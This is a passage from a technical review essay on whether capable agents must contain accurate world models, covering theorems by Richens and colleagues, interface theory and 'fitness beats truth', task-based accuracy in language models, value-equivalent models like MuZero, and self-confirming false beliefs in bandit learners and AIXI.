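The second theorem covers agents that are perfect at goals they must reach with a single action, but may fail at longer ones. Suppose the robot only ever has to reach the far side of the door with one action, and can either push the door or ring a bell. If ringing works 10% of the time, pushing is the right choice whether it works 90% of the time or 20%.

We can infer from the robot's choice that pushing is at least as good as ringing, but not how often either works. In the proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, and the probability of success can be anything from 0 to 1. Accurate probabilities become necessary only when goals have several steps, because the agent must then compare combinations of outcomes instead of picking the single most likely outcome.

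### Recovering a model from trained agents

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience, with ten agents for each amount. The experience came from a policy that chose every action at random, so the agents did not choose their own data. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from this data and used them to plan. The recovery method had access only to the agent's choices, not to these estimates.

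The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of training data | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. The error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

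Deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error, but more training data continued to reduce it. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps give about 100 tries at each. If an outcome has a one-in-five chance, an estimate from 100 tries is typically wrong by about 0.03, close to the error that remained. The method was probably recovering each agent's own model, including its mistakes from limited data.

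The experiment shows that the recovery method works. Because the researchers had built a model into every agent, the experiment does not test whether an agent trained only to earn reward would develop one by itself.

### Agents that choose at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that agents never choose at random. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between flashing and beeping succeeds half the time whatever the door is like, so it always does at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Its error limits are also looser. With $\delta = 0.04$ and goals of depth 49, the estimate of a 50% probability can be off by about 0.19 instead of 0.10.

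The other assumption is that agents observe the whole state, but Cifuentes shows that the theorem holds even for an agent that can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A robot without sensors can wander at random, and it will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It only has to get the opening signal right. It may then achieve its goal without ever finding out, because the goal depends on what happens, not on what the robot observes.

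Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and explains how it could fail. If the goals referred to observations instead of states, and every state looked the same, even a perfect agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) deals more directly with hidden facts. It considers agents that do well on average at tasks that depend on predicting the results of actions. Their memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions. Suppose someone locks the corridor door on some days, out of the robot's sight. If the robot bets well on whether it will get through, its internal state after hearing that the door is locked must differ from its state after hearing that the door is open.

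Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most seven successes in ten pushes" covers 968 different sequences of results, but goals with only two permitted sequences are enough. For example, the robot might have to either get through several times in a row or fail once. With the 70% door, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. A perfect robot would try for three successes but would choose the failure over four, so its choices place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that with these goals the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

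### Agents that cope with changed conditions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) give an earlier theorem about an agent with a single task in changing conditions. The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a forecast or a diagnosis. Someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, and the agent knows what the intervention was. They prove that if the agent still decides almost as well as possible after every such intervention, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its reward, including those it can't observe.

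The barometer from the third section can show how this works. Storms followed 90% of natural low readings but only 50% of the readings that a technician forced low. Suppose that an agent sees the needle and closes a harbour whenever the chance of a storm is above 70%. The technician forces the needle low on a random share $q$ of days, and the agent knows $q$ but not which days. The chance of a storm after a low reading is then

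$$\frac{0.45 + 0.05q}{0.5 + 0.5q},$$

which equals 0.7 when $q = 1/3$. The best agent therefore closes the harbour after low readings if the technician intervenes on fewer than a third of days, and leaves it open if she intervenes on more. An agent that took the needle to be a cause of storms would close it every time. The share at which the agent changes its decision reveals how the needle and storms are related. The proof looks for similar switching points for all the other variables.

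The model recovered from a perfect agent is exact, except in rare environments where the probabilities happen to hide a variable's influence. If the agent is slightly short of perfect, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed conditions than to pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that in a fixed environment, an agent can plan perfectly if it knows which combinations of facts follow each action, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. It does need to know this once somebody intervenes on one of the facts.

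### Maps in agents that can't see

These theorems describe idealised agents. The blind navigation agents from the first section are trained networks, but they had only one kind of goal and could not observe the layout of a house. The main theorem also assumes that the environment never changes, whereas every test put these agents in an unfamiliar house. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies theoretically what an agent's memory must contain in this situation, when the agent has not been told which environment it is in.

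Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Each plan's score was the floor space marked free on both it and the true plan, divided by the space marked free on either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. After an agent had followed one wall, the network often correctly drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of this knowledge came from the drawing network, which had learned what houses usually look like.

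The agents' behaviour also suggested that they had maps. As the first section described, a second agent took shorter paths when it started with the first agent's memory. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start. A list of the turns in the original route would not obviously help with the return journey.

But the maps retained little about the parts of the house that did not help an agent reach its goal. When the researchers tried to read an agent's past positions from its memory, they got worse results for detours that had looped back on themselves.

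Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of similar maps in agents with a depth camera, and suggest that these agents had easier ways to solve the task. This fits Brooks's view, because an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. Failing to read a map from an agent's memory doesn't prove that the agent has no map, but it does show that success at one task is weak evidence of a map.

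### Does the theorem favour learners that act?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to competent agents however they were trained. For example, if a programmer gave a robot an accurate floor plan and a planning program, the robot would meet the theorem's conditions before its first trip.

To conclude that acting makes representations accurate, one would also have to show that acting makes agents competent at many long goals. Training for reward may not be enough. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but warn that the agent will fail if its data don't contain the necessary information. An agent that acts can still lack that information, as the heating example in the third section showed.

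Richens and colleagues give one reason to expect that acting will matter. Many real environments are too complex, or provide too little data, for anyone to learn an accurate model in advance. The theorem implies that in such environments no agent can be reliable at long tasks from the start. They conclude that agents will have to learn partly while they work, at whatever speed the environment allows.

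Even a fully competent agent might not contain a model in the ordinary sense. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the information exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. With 20 states, 5 actions and 24 attempts per goal, a table of about 48,000 opening moves would contain everything that the proof extracts. No entry would predict anything, and the agent could not use the table to work out a probability, so the table would not be a model by Thobani's standard.

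A table is a much less plausible explanation for an agent that is good at every goal, since Cifuentes shows that the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A network with limited capacity would probably have to store the probabilities more compactly and calculate its choices from them. But this argument depends on the network's limited capacity, which the theorem doesn't assume. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. The theorem does prove this if a world model is any information from which someone could reconstruct the environment's behaviour, but not if it is a part of the agent that makes predictions. Zhu notes that people use the term in both ways.

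The theorem also covers only facts that affect the agent's goals. The proof deals with one transition at a time, using goals that involve that transition, so it gets a model of the whole environment by requiring competence at goals that involve every state and every action. These include goals such as pushing a door 250 times and getting through no more than 170 times, which few people would train a robot to do or test it on.

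## When is a distorted representation more useful than an accurate one?

The theorem about general agents in the last section applies only to agents that are good at many goals. An agent with few goals can do better with a representation that leaves out or rearranges facts. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs hatch only if the water is neither too salty nor too fresh. The frog's senses can produce only a few different states, called percepts. The frog could use them to tell low salinity from high, or to tell water where its eggs will hatch from water where they won't.

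A frog might lay its eggs in pools with 11 levels of salinity, where the payoffs from the freshest level to the saltiest are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. If the frog has only two percepts, it might use one for levels 1 to 5 and the other for levels 6 to 11. It then knows which pools are saltier, but this hardly helps, because the average payoff is 9.2 in the fresher pools and 11 in the saltier ones. If it instead uses one percept for levels 4 to 8 and the other for everything else, the averages are 17.6 and 4. The frog can now find good water, but it can't tell a pool that is too fresh from one that is too salty.

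Both codes divide the eleven levels into a group of five and a group of six, so they carry the same amount of information about salinity, just under one bit (the information in a fair coin toss). A code can even carry more information than another and be less useful. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an agent that has to name the first digit. With a code that keeps only the first digit, which carries one bit, the agent is always right. With a code that identifies 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10, which carries 1.5 bits on average, the agent is right 75% of the time.

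If extra distinctions require no extra resources, adding them to a code while keeping the existing ones never lowers the best payoff an agent can get from it. A frog with eleven percepts could know the exact salinity and also choose the best pool. The good-water code gives a higher payoff only because the frog can make so few distinctions.

### Interface theory and "fitness beats truth"

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that human perception resembles the good-water code. His interface theory compares what we perceive to the icons on a computer desktop, which help people edit files by hiding the circuits underneath. On this view, even space and time may belong to the interface rather than the world. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that natural selection tunes perception to fitness rather than truth, because fitness depends on the organism, its state and the type of action as well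 as on the world. In simulations by Hoffman and his colleagues, agents with codes tuned to the world's structure went extinct when they competed with agents whose codes were tuned to payoffs, unless payoffs rose or fell steadily with the quantity perceived.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) supports the theory with a theorem about two strategies. An agent using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each percept, then chooses the percept whose state has the highest fitness. An agent using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the states that could lie behind each percept, weighted by probability, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

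Their example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 fitness points. The first makes up a seventh of the food in the environment and the other two make up three sevenths each. Each food can produce either of two sensations, and Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Sensation | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

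A Truth agent takes the first sensation to come from the food worth 4 points and the second from the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 points on average. A Fitness-only agent chooses the second and averages 6.6 points, because the second sensation is more likely than the first to come from the rare food worth 20.

The theorem considers all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities. If there are $|X|$ percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

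$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

which is a third for four percepts and 98% for a hundred. A Fitness-only agent picks the percept with the highest average fitness by definition, so a Truth agent's first choice can never be better. The rest of the proof estimates how often the two agents have the same favourite. That estimate assumes no relation between fitness and probability, and allows fitness to jump about wildly from one state to the next. In an environment where similar states have similar payoffs, the fitness of the most probable state is often close to the average, so the two agents should agree more often.

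A more serious problem is that the Truth strategy uses accurate probabilities poorly. Both agents start with the same correct probabilities for the states of the world, but the Truth agent acts only on its best guess, while the Fitness-only agent needs all the probabilities to calculate its averages. So the theorem shows that an agent should not act only on its best guess, which is standard advice in decision theory, but not that an agent can gain from having wrong probabilities. Prakash and colleagues go further and conclude that perception isn't inference about the objective world at all. They adopt the Bayesian framework to refute it, but Bayesian decision theory itself recommends the Fitness-only strategy.

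Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that perception tuned to fitness outperforms accurate perception only for animals with very few possible actions. An animal that uses vision to control its movements has a huge number of possible actions, so Worden thinks it needs an accurate model of the space around it.

### A frog with several goals

The good-water code was the better of the two for laying eggs. But the frog may also eat fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh pools, and it may need to hide from a predator that avoids salt. Let the payoff for larvae fall evenly from 20 at level 1 to 0 at level 11, and let the payoff for hiding rise evenly from 0 to 20. If the frog can always choose between one pool of each kind, its average payoffs are:

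| Goal | Good-water code | Salinity code |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11 |
| Eating larvae | 10 | 16 |
| Hiding | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 37.6 | 42 |

The good-water code is useless for eating and hiding, because both of its groups contain equal shares of fresh and salty water. It still comes out slightly ahead, 27.6 to 27, if the frog only lays eggs and eats, but it falls behind when the frog also has to hide.

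Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution. They used eleven resources with a natural order, like levels of salinity, and two percepts, red and green.

1. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents. Each agent had its own random code, which assigned red or green to every resource.
2. In each of 100 rounds, the agents chose from between two and eleven resources. The payoffs came from a task drawn at random from a fixed set. An agent knew the current task and worked out which colour was worth more on average, but it could not change its code.
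3. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff. Each of the eleven colours in an offspring's code had a 0.1% chance of switching.
4. The process ran for 1,500 generations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each size of task set.

They then checked whether the most common code in the final generation was "veridical", meaning that its red resources all came before or all came after its green ones.

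| Tasks in the set | Simulations in which a veridical code won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% is mostly luck, because when a single task happens to have its best resources near one end, separating good resources from bad also preserves their order. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the final agents split the resources, in order, into groups of five and six. Another 11% had codes that differed from a veridical code only in the last resource at one end.

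Random tasks are often similar, so it takes many of them to provide much variety. In simulations with only two tasks, veridical codes won 10% of the time when the payoffs were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. The researchers got these results even though roughly 99% of possible codes are out of order and they had excluded tasks whose payoffs rise or fall steadily, which favour order.

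### What the result depends on

Berke and colleagues took their definition of "veridical" from Hoffman, who asks whether perceptions preserve the structure of the part of the world they cover. This is a low standard when there are only two percepts, and the winning agents couldn't tell resource 1 from resource 5. The simulations show that selection can favour codes that preserve order, which is a much weaker claim than that humans see the world as it is.

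The result also requires each agent to use the same code for every goal. A frog whose perception changed with its goals could use the good-water code when laying eggs and another when feeding. Berke and colleagues think human perception is less flexible than this, and point to visual illusions, which persist even after people learn about them. Other psychologists disagree, so Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on perception not changing with goals.

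The goals must also be numerous and varied compared with what the agent can perceive. An agent that perceives along more dimensions than it has tasks can devote a separate dimension to each task. Neural networks often have thousands of internal units, so a network with a handful of tasks could use different units for each and never form a general picture of its environment. Berke and colleagues accept that interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle that wants only one thing from its ball of dung.

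Finally, neighbouring resources must have similar payoffs. If payoffs were unrelated to the order of the resources, Berke and colleagues would expect every code to be equally common.

### Hoffman and his critics

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason why serving more fitness functions should make perception truer, but they left the question open until someone modelled it. Prakash and colleagues later answered an objection about fitness functions that change over time, arguing that both strategies face the same function at any given moment, so Fitness-only still wins. This reply works for an agent that can recalculate the average payoff of each percept, but not for one whose percepts have already merged fresh water with salty, because recalculating can't recover the difference.

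Another dispute is about what perceptions represent. Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) includes Hoffman's summary of three criticisms by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, which Hoffman and his colleagues had answered in 2015. Cohen held that they misunderstand representation, that their argument actually supports accurate perception of fitness payoffs, and that nobody can call a perception true or false before specifying its content. Hoffman holds that his tests need no theory of content because they only check whether perceptions preserve structure.

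Cohen's criticism matters in the frog example because whether the percept is accurate depends on what it represents. If it means "good water for eggs", it is accurate, since whether eggs would hatch in a pool is a fact about the pool. It is a distortion only if it is supposed to represent salinity. Hoffman can reply that the percept does not preserve the order of salinity levels, whatever it means. Both can be right, because a percept can be accurate about one property without preserving the structure of another.

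Manolo Martínez, whose theory of the frog's tongue-flick appeared in the second section, published a family of counterexamples to interface theory in 2019. He argues that Hoffman's result holds only for agents that respond to simple cues. When an agent has to combine several pieces of information to work out what is useful, each piece may have to describe the world as it is. For example, suppose a frog's body is short of salt half the time, when it needs a salty pool, and has too much salt the other half, when it needs a fresh one. Its eyes can detect the salinity of a pool but not the state of its body. The most useful signal they can send is the salinity itself, which the brain can combine with a signal from the body. They can't signal "good water", because a salty pool is good only half the time. The frog's changing needs have the same effect here as a changing goal.

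A changing environment may have a similar effect. Angelucci argues in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that detecting apparently useless information there increases an organism's fitness up to a point, even if the organism uses no more bits than its rivals.

### Which distinctions does selection keep?

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, provides the mathematical theory that Hoffman and Singh had called for. An agent has one fixed code, and each task $f$ gives every state of the world a value that the agent has to estimate from its percept. The "task distance" between two states is the average, over all the agent's tasks, of the squared difference in their values:

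$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\right].$$

Salinity levels 1 and 11 are both worth 0 to a frog laying eggs. If that is its only task, the distance between them is 0 and the frog loses nothing by merging them. If half its decisions are about larvae, for which the two levels are worth 20 and 0, the distance becomes $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 400 = 200$.

Dalla Riva proves that a code allows perfect estimates if and only if it merges only states at distance 0. Such a code keeps every distinction the tasks depend on and can drop the rest without loss. Adding a task may require new distinctions, but it never makes an old one unnecessary. If the agent has too few percepts to keep every needed distinction, the best code merges states that are rare or that the tasks hardly distinguish. In the paper's model of evolution, a large population moves towards the best code that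 mutations can reach from its starting point, which may not be the best possible.

This theory's standard of accuracy is weaker than that of Berke and colleagues, because swapping the percepts around makes no difference to how well an agent can estimate values. A frog that used eleven percepts for the eleven levels of salinity, in scrambled order, would therefore count as fully accurate. The theory guarantees that the relevant facts can be recovered from the agent's internal states, for example by a suitable probe, but not that those states are arranged like the world.

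One of Dalla Riva's simulations also shows that agents' performance is a poor indicator of their accuracy. The simulation compared six families of tasks, and the agents had enough percepts to distinguish all eleven states. About 65% of agents evolved to do so in the family that separated the states most clearly, compared with about 15% in another family and almost none in the other four. Yet the population with the largest share of these accurate agents also had the highest average error, because its remaining agents confused states that mattered a lot, while agents in the other populations mostly confused states that hardly mattered.

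### The same theory for language models

A language model's training text depends on the state of the world, but only some differences between states affect the text. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats each passage as a next-token prediction task. The lowest prediction loss a model can reach is the uncertainty that would remain even if the state of the world were known, plus an excess that depends on which states the model merges. This excess is zero if and only if merged states give the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context.

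A hospital's daily reports might come half from days when a corridor is open and half from days when it is locked. After the words "The corridor is", the next word is "open" 90% of the time on open days and 10% of the time on locked days. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of day will predict "open" with probability 0.5, and its average loss on that word will be 1 bit, which is 0.53 bits more than the 0.47 bits for a model that does distinguish them. If only one word in a hundred depends on the corridor, the difference averages about 0.005 bits per word, so preserving the distinction reduces the training loss very little.

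To make the theory favor simplicity, Dalla Riva adds a penalty of $\beta$ for every bit of information the model keeps about the state of the world. Distinguishing open days from locked ones takes one bit, so the model should merge them if $\beta$ is greater than 0.005. The penalty is an assumption, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that real training includes it. If training does favor simplicity in this way, models will first lose facts that rarely affect the text, however important those facts are to people.

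Even a model with zero excess loss on its training text can fail when users need finer distinctions than that text required. If the hospital's reports never depend on the corridor, a perfect predictor of those reports can treat days when the corridor is open and days when it is locked alike. A delivery robot that asks the model for a route will get the same answer on both. According to Dalla Riva, no prompt can fix this if the model responds identically to evidence of the two states in every context. Asking the model to reason step by step can help it use distinctions it already makes, but can't add new ones. In practice, two different prompts rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, but the difference must be large enough to use.

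The argument depends on the model's weights staying the same across tasks. If developers fine-tune a separate copy for each task, each copy has to perform only one task, and Hoffman's argument for interfaces applies again.

Dalla Riva tested part of the theory on models trained to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The test compared how well the models predicted real code and the same code with its brackets shuffled. A model trained on code without brackets predicted both equally well. When a tenth of the training code included brackets, the model predicted real code better, by 0.46 on the paper's measure, and when all of it did, the gap was 0.78. The training data didn't label which code was valid. The experiment supports the claim that a model learns a distinction only if it affects the training text, but these models were tiny, and the theorems describe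 the best possible model rather than the one training produces.

### World models that only need to predict value

Designers of reinforcement learning systems can choose how accurate a world model should be. The obvious approach is to train it to predict everything the agent will observe, but much of that may be irrelevant to the agent's reward. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed an alternative, the value equivalence principle. It says that a model is good enough for planning if it gives the same values as the real environment. More precisely, take a set of policies $\pi$ and a set of functions $v$ that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if they always agree on

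$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $p$ the probability of the next state, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards.

For instance, a faulty lift takes the hospital robot to the second floor half the time and to the basement the other half. On one errand, the second floor is worth 10, the first floor 5 and the basement 0. A model in which the lift always stops at the first floor gives the right value for taking the lift, 5, although it is wrong about every trip. On another errand, the first floor is worth 10 and the other floors are worth nothing. The same model now gives the lift a value of 10, when the true value is 0. Only the true model of the lift gives the right value for both errands.

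Grimm and colleagues proved that the more policies and value functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify, and only the true environment qualifies for all of them. But in 2021 they showed that several different models can qualify if a model only has to predict each policy's long-term reward for a single reward function, even if it must be right about every policy. All of these models lead to an optimal policy, although they may leave out much of the environment. So varying the policies isn't enough to force a model to be accurate, and the goals have to vary as well.

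The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules, and it matched or exceeded an earlier system that had the rules of the board games. One part of MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third uses a hidden state to predict which moves a search would favour and how well the game will go. Training compares the predicted rewards, moves and values with what happened in the game and with the results of the search. It doesn't require a hidden state to match the board, or MuZero to predict the next screen image.

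MuZero's hidden states may contain the board, since predicting who will win requires knowing a lot about it. But in 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on, which fits the theory and limits how much MuZero can improve by planning further. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search concentrates on moves its policy already favours, where the model is more accurate.

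An agent can also develop a predictive model without being trained to predict. Daniel Freeman, David Ha and Luke Metz showed this in 2019 by often preventing agents from seeing their environment. At each step, an agent received either the real observation or the output of a second network, which had access only to the previous input and the agent's action. The researchers optimised both networks for reward alone. The second network learned to roughly predict what the agent would have seen, because the agent couldn't act well without those predictions. In a task where agents had to swing up a pole on a moving cart, they performed well even when they rarely saw the real cart. Some of the models were good enough to train a new agent from scratch, which then worked in the real task. But the models were imperfect, and nothing in the training corrected errors that didn't affect reward. The blind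 navigation agents' maps were selective in the same way.

### When one mistake is much worse than another

People often argue that false beliefs are useful when some errors are far more costly than others. Imagine an animal that hears a rustle in the grass. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 100 units of fitness. If it runs and there is no predator, it loses 1. Let $p$ be the probability of a predator. Staying costs $100p$ on average and running costs $1-p$, so the animal should run when

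$$100p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{1}{101}.$$

If the probability of danger is 5%, the animal should run, even though 19 out of 20 such escapes will be unnecessary. An observer might conclude that the animal greatly overestimates the danger.

The animal can correctly believe that the probability is 5% and still run, because it knows how much worse one mistake is than the other. But a false belief could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a second animal multiplies the odds of a predator by 100 and treats both mistakes as equally bad. It turns odds of 1 to 19 into 100 to 19, so it believes that the probability is 84%, and it runs whenever its estimate is above 50%. Its estimate is above 50% exactly when the true probability is above 1/101, so the two animals always make the same choice.

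The two animals behave differently when each reuses its estimate for another decision. Suppose each must decide whether to dig a burrow near the rustle, and both possible mistakes would be equally bad. The first animal digs because it thinks a predator is unlikely, while the second gives up a good site. The second could correct for its bias by dividing its odds by 100, but it would then be using the accurate probability.

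Like the first animal, the Fitness-only agents in Prakash and colleagues' theorem keep beliefs separate from values. They choose the sensation that is more likely to come from the best food, without believing that this food is the most probable one. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction in 2009 when they reviewed possible cases of false beliefs favoured by evolution. They excluded cases that a cautious policy for action could explain without a false belief, and accepted only positive illusions, such as people's inflated views of their own abilities.

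Dalla Riva notes that very harmful errors can even increase the pressure for accuracy, because merging the states involved then causes larger losses. For example, an animal that loses 100 units each time it misses a predator has a strong reason to learn to tell a predator's rustle from the wind.

A system that makes only one kind of decision, with fixed penalties for errors, can still have distorted beliefs. The second animal does just as well as the first if it never has to choose a burrow, much as Plantinga's Paul survives despite his mistaken ideas about tigers. Training that always penalises misses a hundred times as much as false alarms doesn't distinguish the two either. Researchers can distinguish them by giving the trained system a new decision that depends on the same probability but has different penalties for errors.

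## When do an agent's own actions hide its errors?

An agent can reach a self-confirming belief from accurate observations and correct reasoning. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this. The risky option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is the better choice. The agent doesn't know this probability and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It always takes the option with the higher expected pay, and the risky one if there is a tie.

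After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule gives the risky option an expected pay of

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

which is below 0.5 exactly when failures outnumber successes. The agent then switches to the safe option and never switches back, because the safe option's pay provides no evidence about the risky one.

Let $r$ be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. The first try fails with probability 0.3, and then the agent quits at once. If it succeeds, the agent is one success ahead, so it has to lose that lead and then fall one behind. Each of these steps has probability $r$, so

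$$r = 0.3 + 0.7r^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. The second is correct because successes outnumber failures in the long run, so the agent has some chance of never falling behind.

So in 43% of cases the agent loses 0.2 per round forever. Most of these agents give up on the risky option after a single try, when they expect a reward of 1/3 from it. They still think there is a 25% chance that it is better than the safe option, but they never try it again. An agent that overestimated the risky option would keep choosing it and soon correct the error, just as the robot in the fourth section soon stopped preferring the locked corridor.

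The agent in this example is greedy, meaning it ignores the value of what it might learn. Planning ahead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) cites a line of economic research, starting with Michael Rothschild in 1974, which found that an agent may end up with false beliefs even if it experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile.

### Which false beliefs can last?

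*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies when a greedy agent can get stuck choosing a worse option. The cause is what the paper calls a decoy, a false account of the options' rewards that is correct about one option and makes it look best, although a better one exists. In the example above, the belief that the safe option yields 0.5 and the risky one 0.4 is a decoy.

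If the agent's hypotheses include a decoy, it has some chance of forever choosing the option that is best under the decoy. The proof gives only a lower limit on this chance, which may be very small. If there is no decoy, the agent's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For instance, an agent that knew the two options' average rewards added up to 1.2 could work out from the safe option's 0.5 that the risky one averages 0.7, without trying it again.

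Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every case of several standard problems where the agent always faces the same choice. Greedy agents can do much better if circumstances vary, because an option that looks bad in one situation may look best in another. If the lift sometimes breaks down, for example, the hospital robot will have to try the corridor that it believes is locked. Variety works when reward depends linearly on the circumstances and the circumstances are diverse enough, but it almost always fails when the agent knows only that similar circumstances bring similar rewards. The main result also covers episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses among whole policies instead of single options.

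An agent can also be wrong about other agents. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes games in which every player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens as a result. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently, but no player sees evidence of the error. Suppose that two robots could share a narrow passage, but one believes the other would never give way, so it always takes a longer route. The other would give way, but the first never learns this because they never meet in the passage.

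Better feedback can remove such errors. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) reviews the standard conditions for this, which are that players observe their own payoffs and that what they learn about the other players does not depend on their own actions. If the two-option agent could see what the risky option would have yielded in every round, it would meet these conditions and learn the truth about that option even while taking the safe one.

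### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) call this bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked, including learning and natural selection, is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones.

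The bias appears even if the agent keeps trying a disappointing option but does so less often. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if its average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because the learner collects more results to correct a high first average than a low one. On average, ten more results shrink an initial average of +1 to about 0.17, while one more result shrinks an initial average of −1 only to about −0.67.

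Taking sample size into account helps Bayesian learners. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average, but that more than half of the learners still fall below that average when payoffs are normally distributed. The bias fades as results accumulate, so it matters most for learners that stop early. Denrell notes that psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People avoid those they distrust, so they never discover when they are mistaken.

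According to Denrell and March, learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the effect. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* proves a similar result for a simple learner that becomes more likely to choose an option each time that option yields a reward. If the learner always adjusts by the same fraction, it may settle permanently on the worse option, but the probability of this approaches zero as the fraction gets smaller. However, a slower learner also takes longer to give up options that really are bad.

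### An agent that never deviates

An agent that cares about the distant future has more reason to experiment, since it could use what it learns for a long time. But the wrong prior can prevent even this agent from experiment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a program could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof works as follows:

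1. Choose any policy that a program could carry out, however foolish, and a small number such as 0.05.
2. Start with an ordinary prior and add one hypothesis, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". It says that everything will be normal as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but that after any deviation the reward will be 0 for ever. Give this hypothesis a weight of about 95%.
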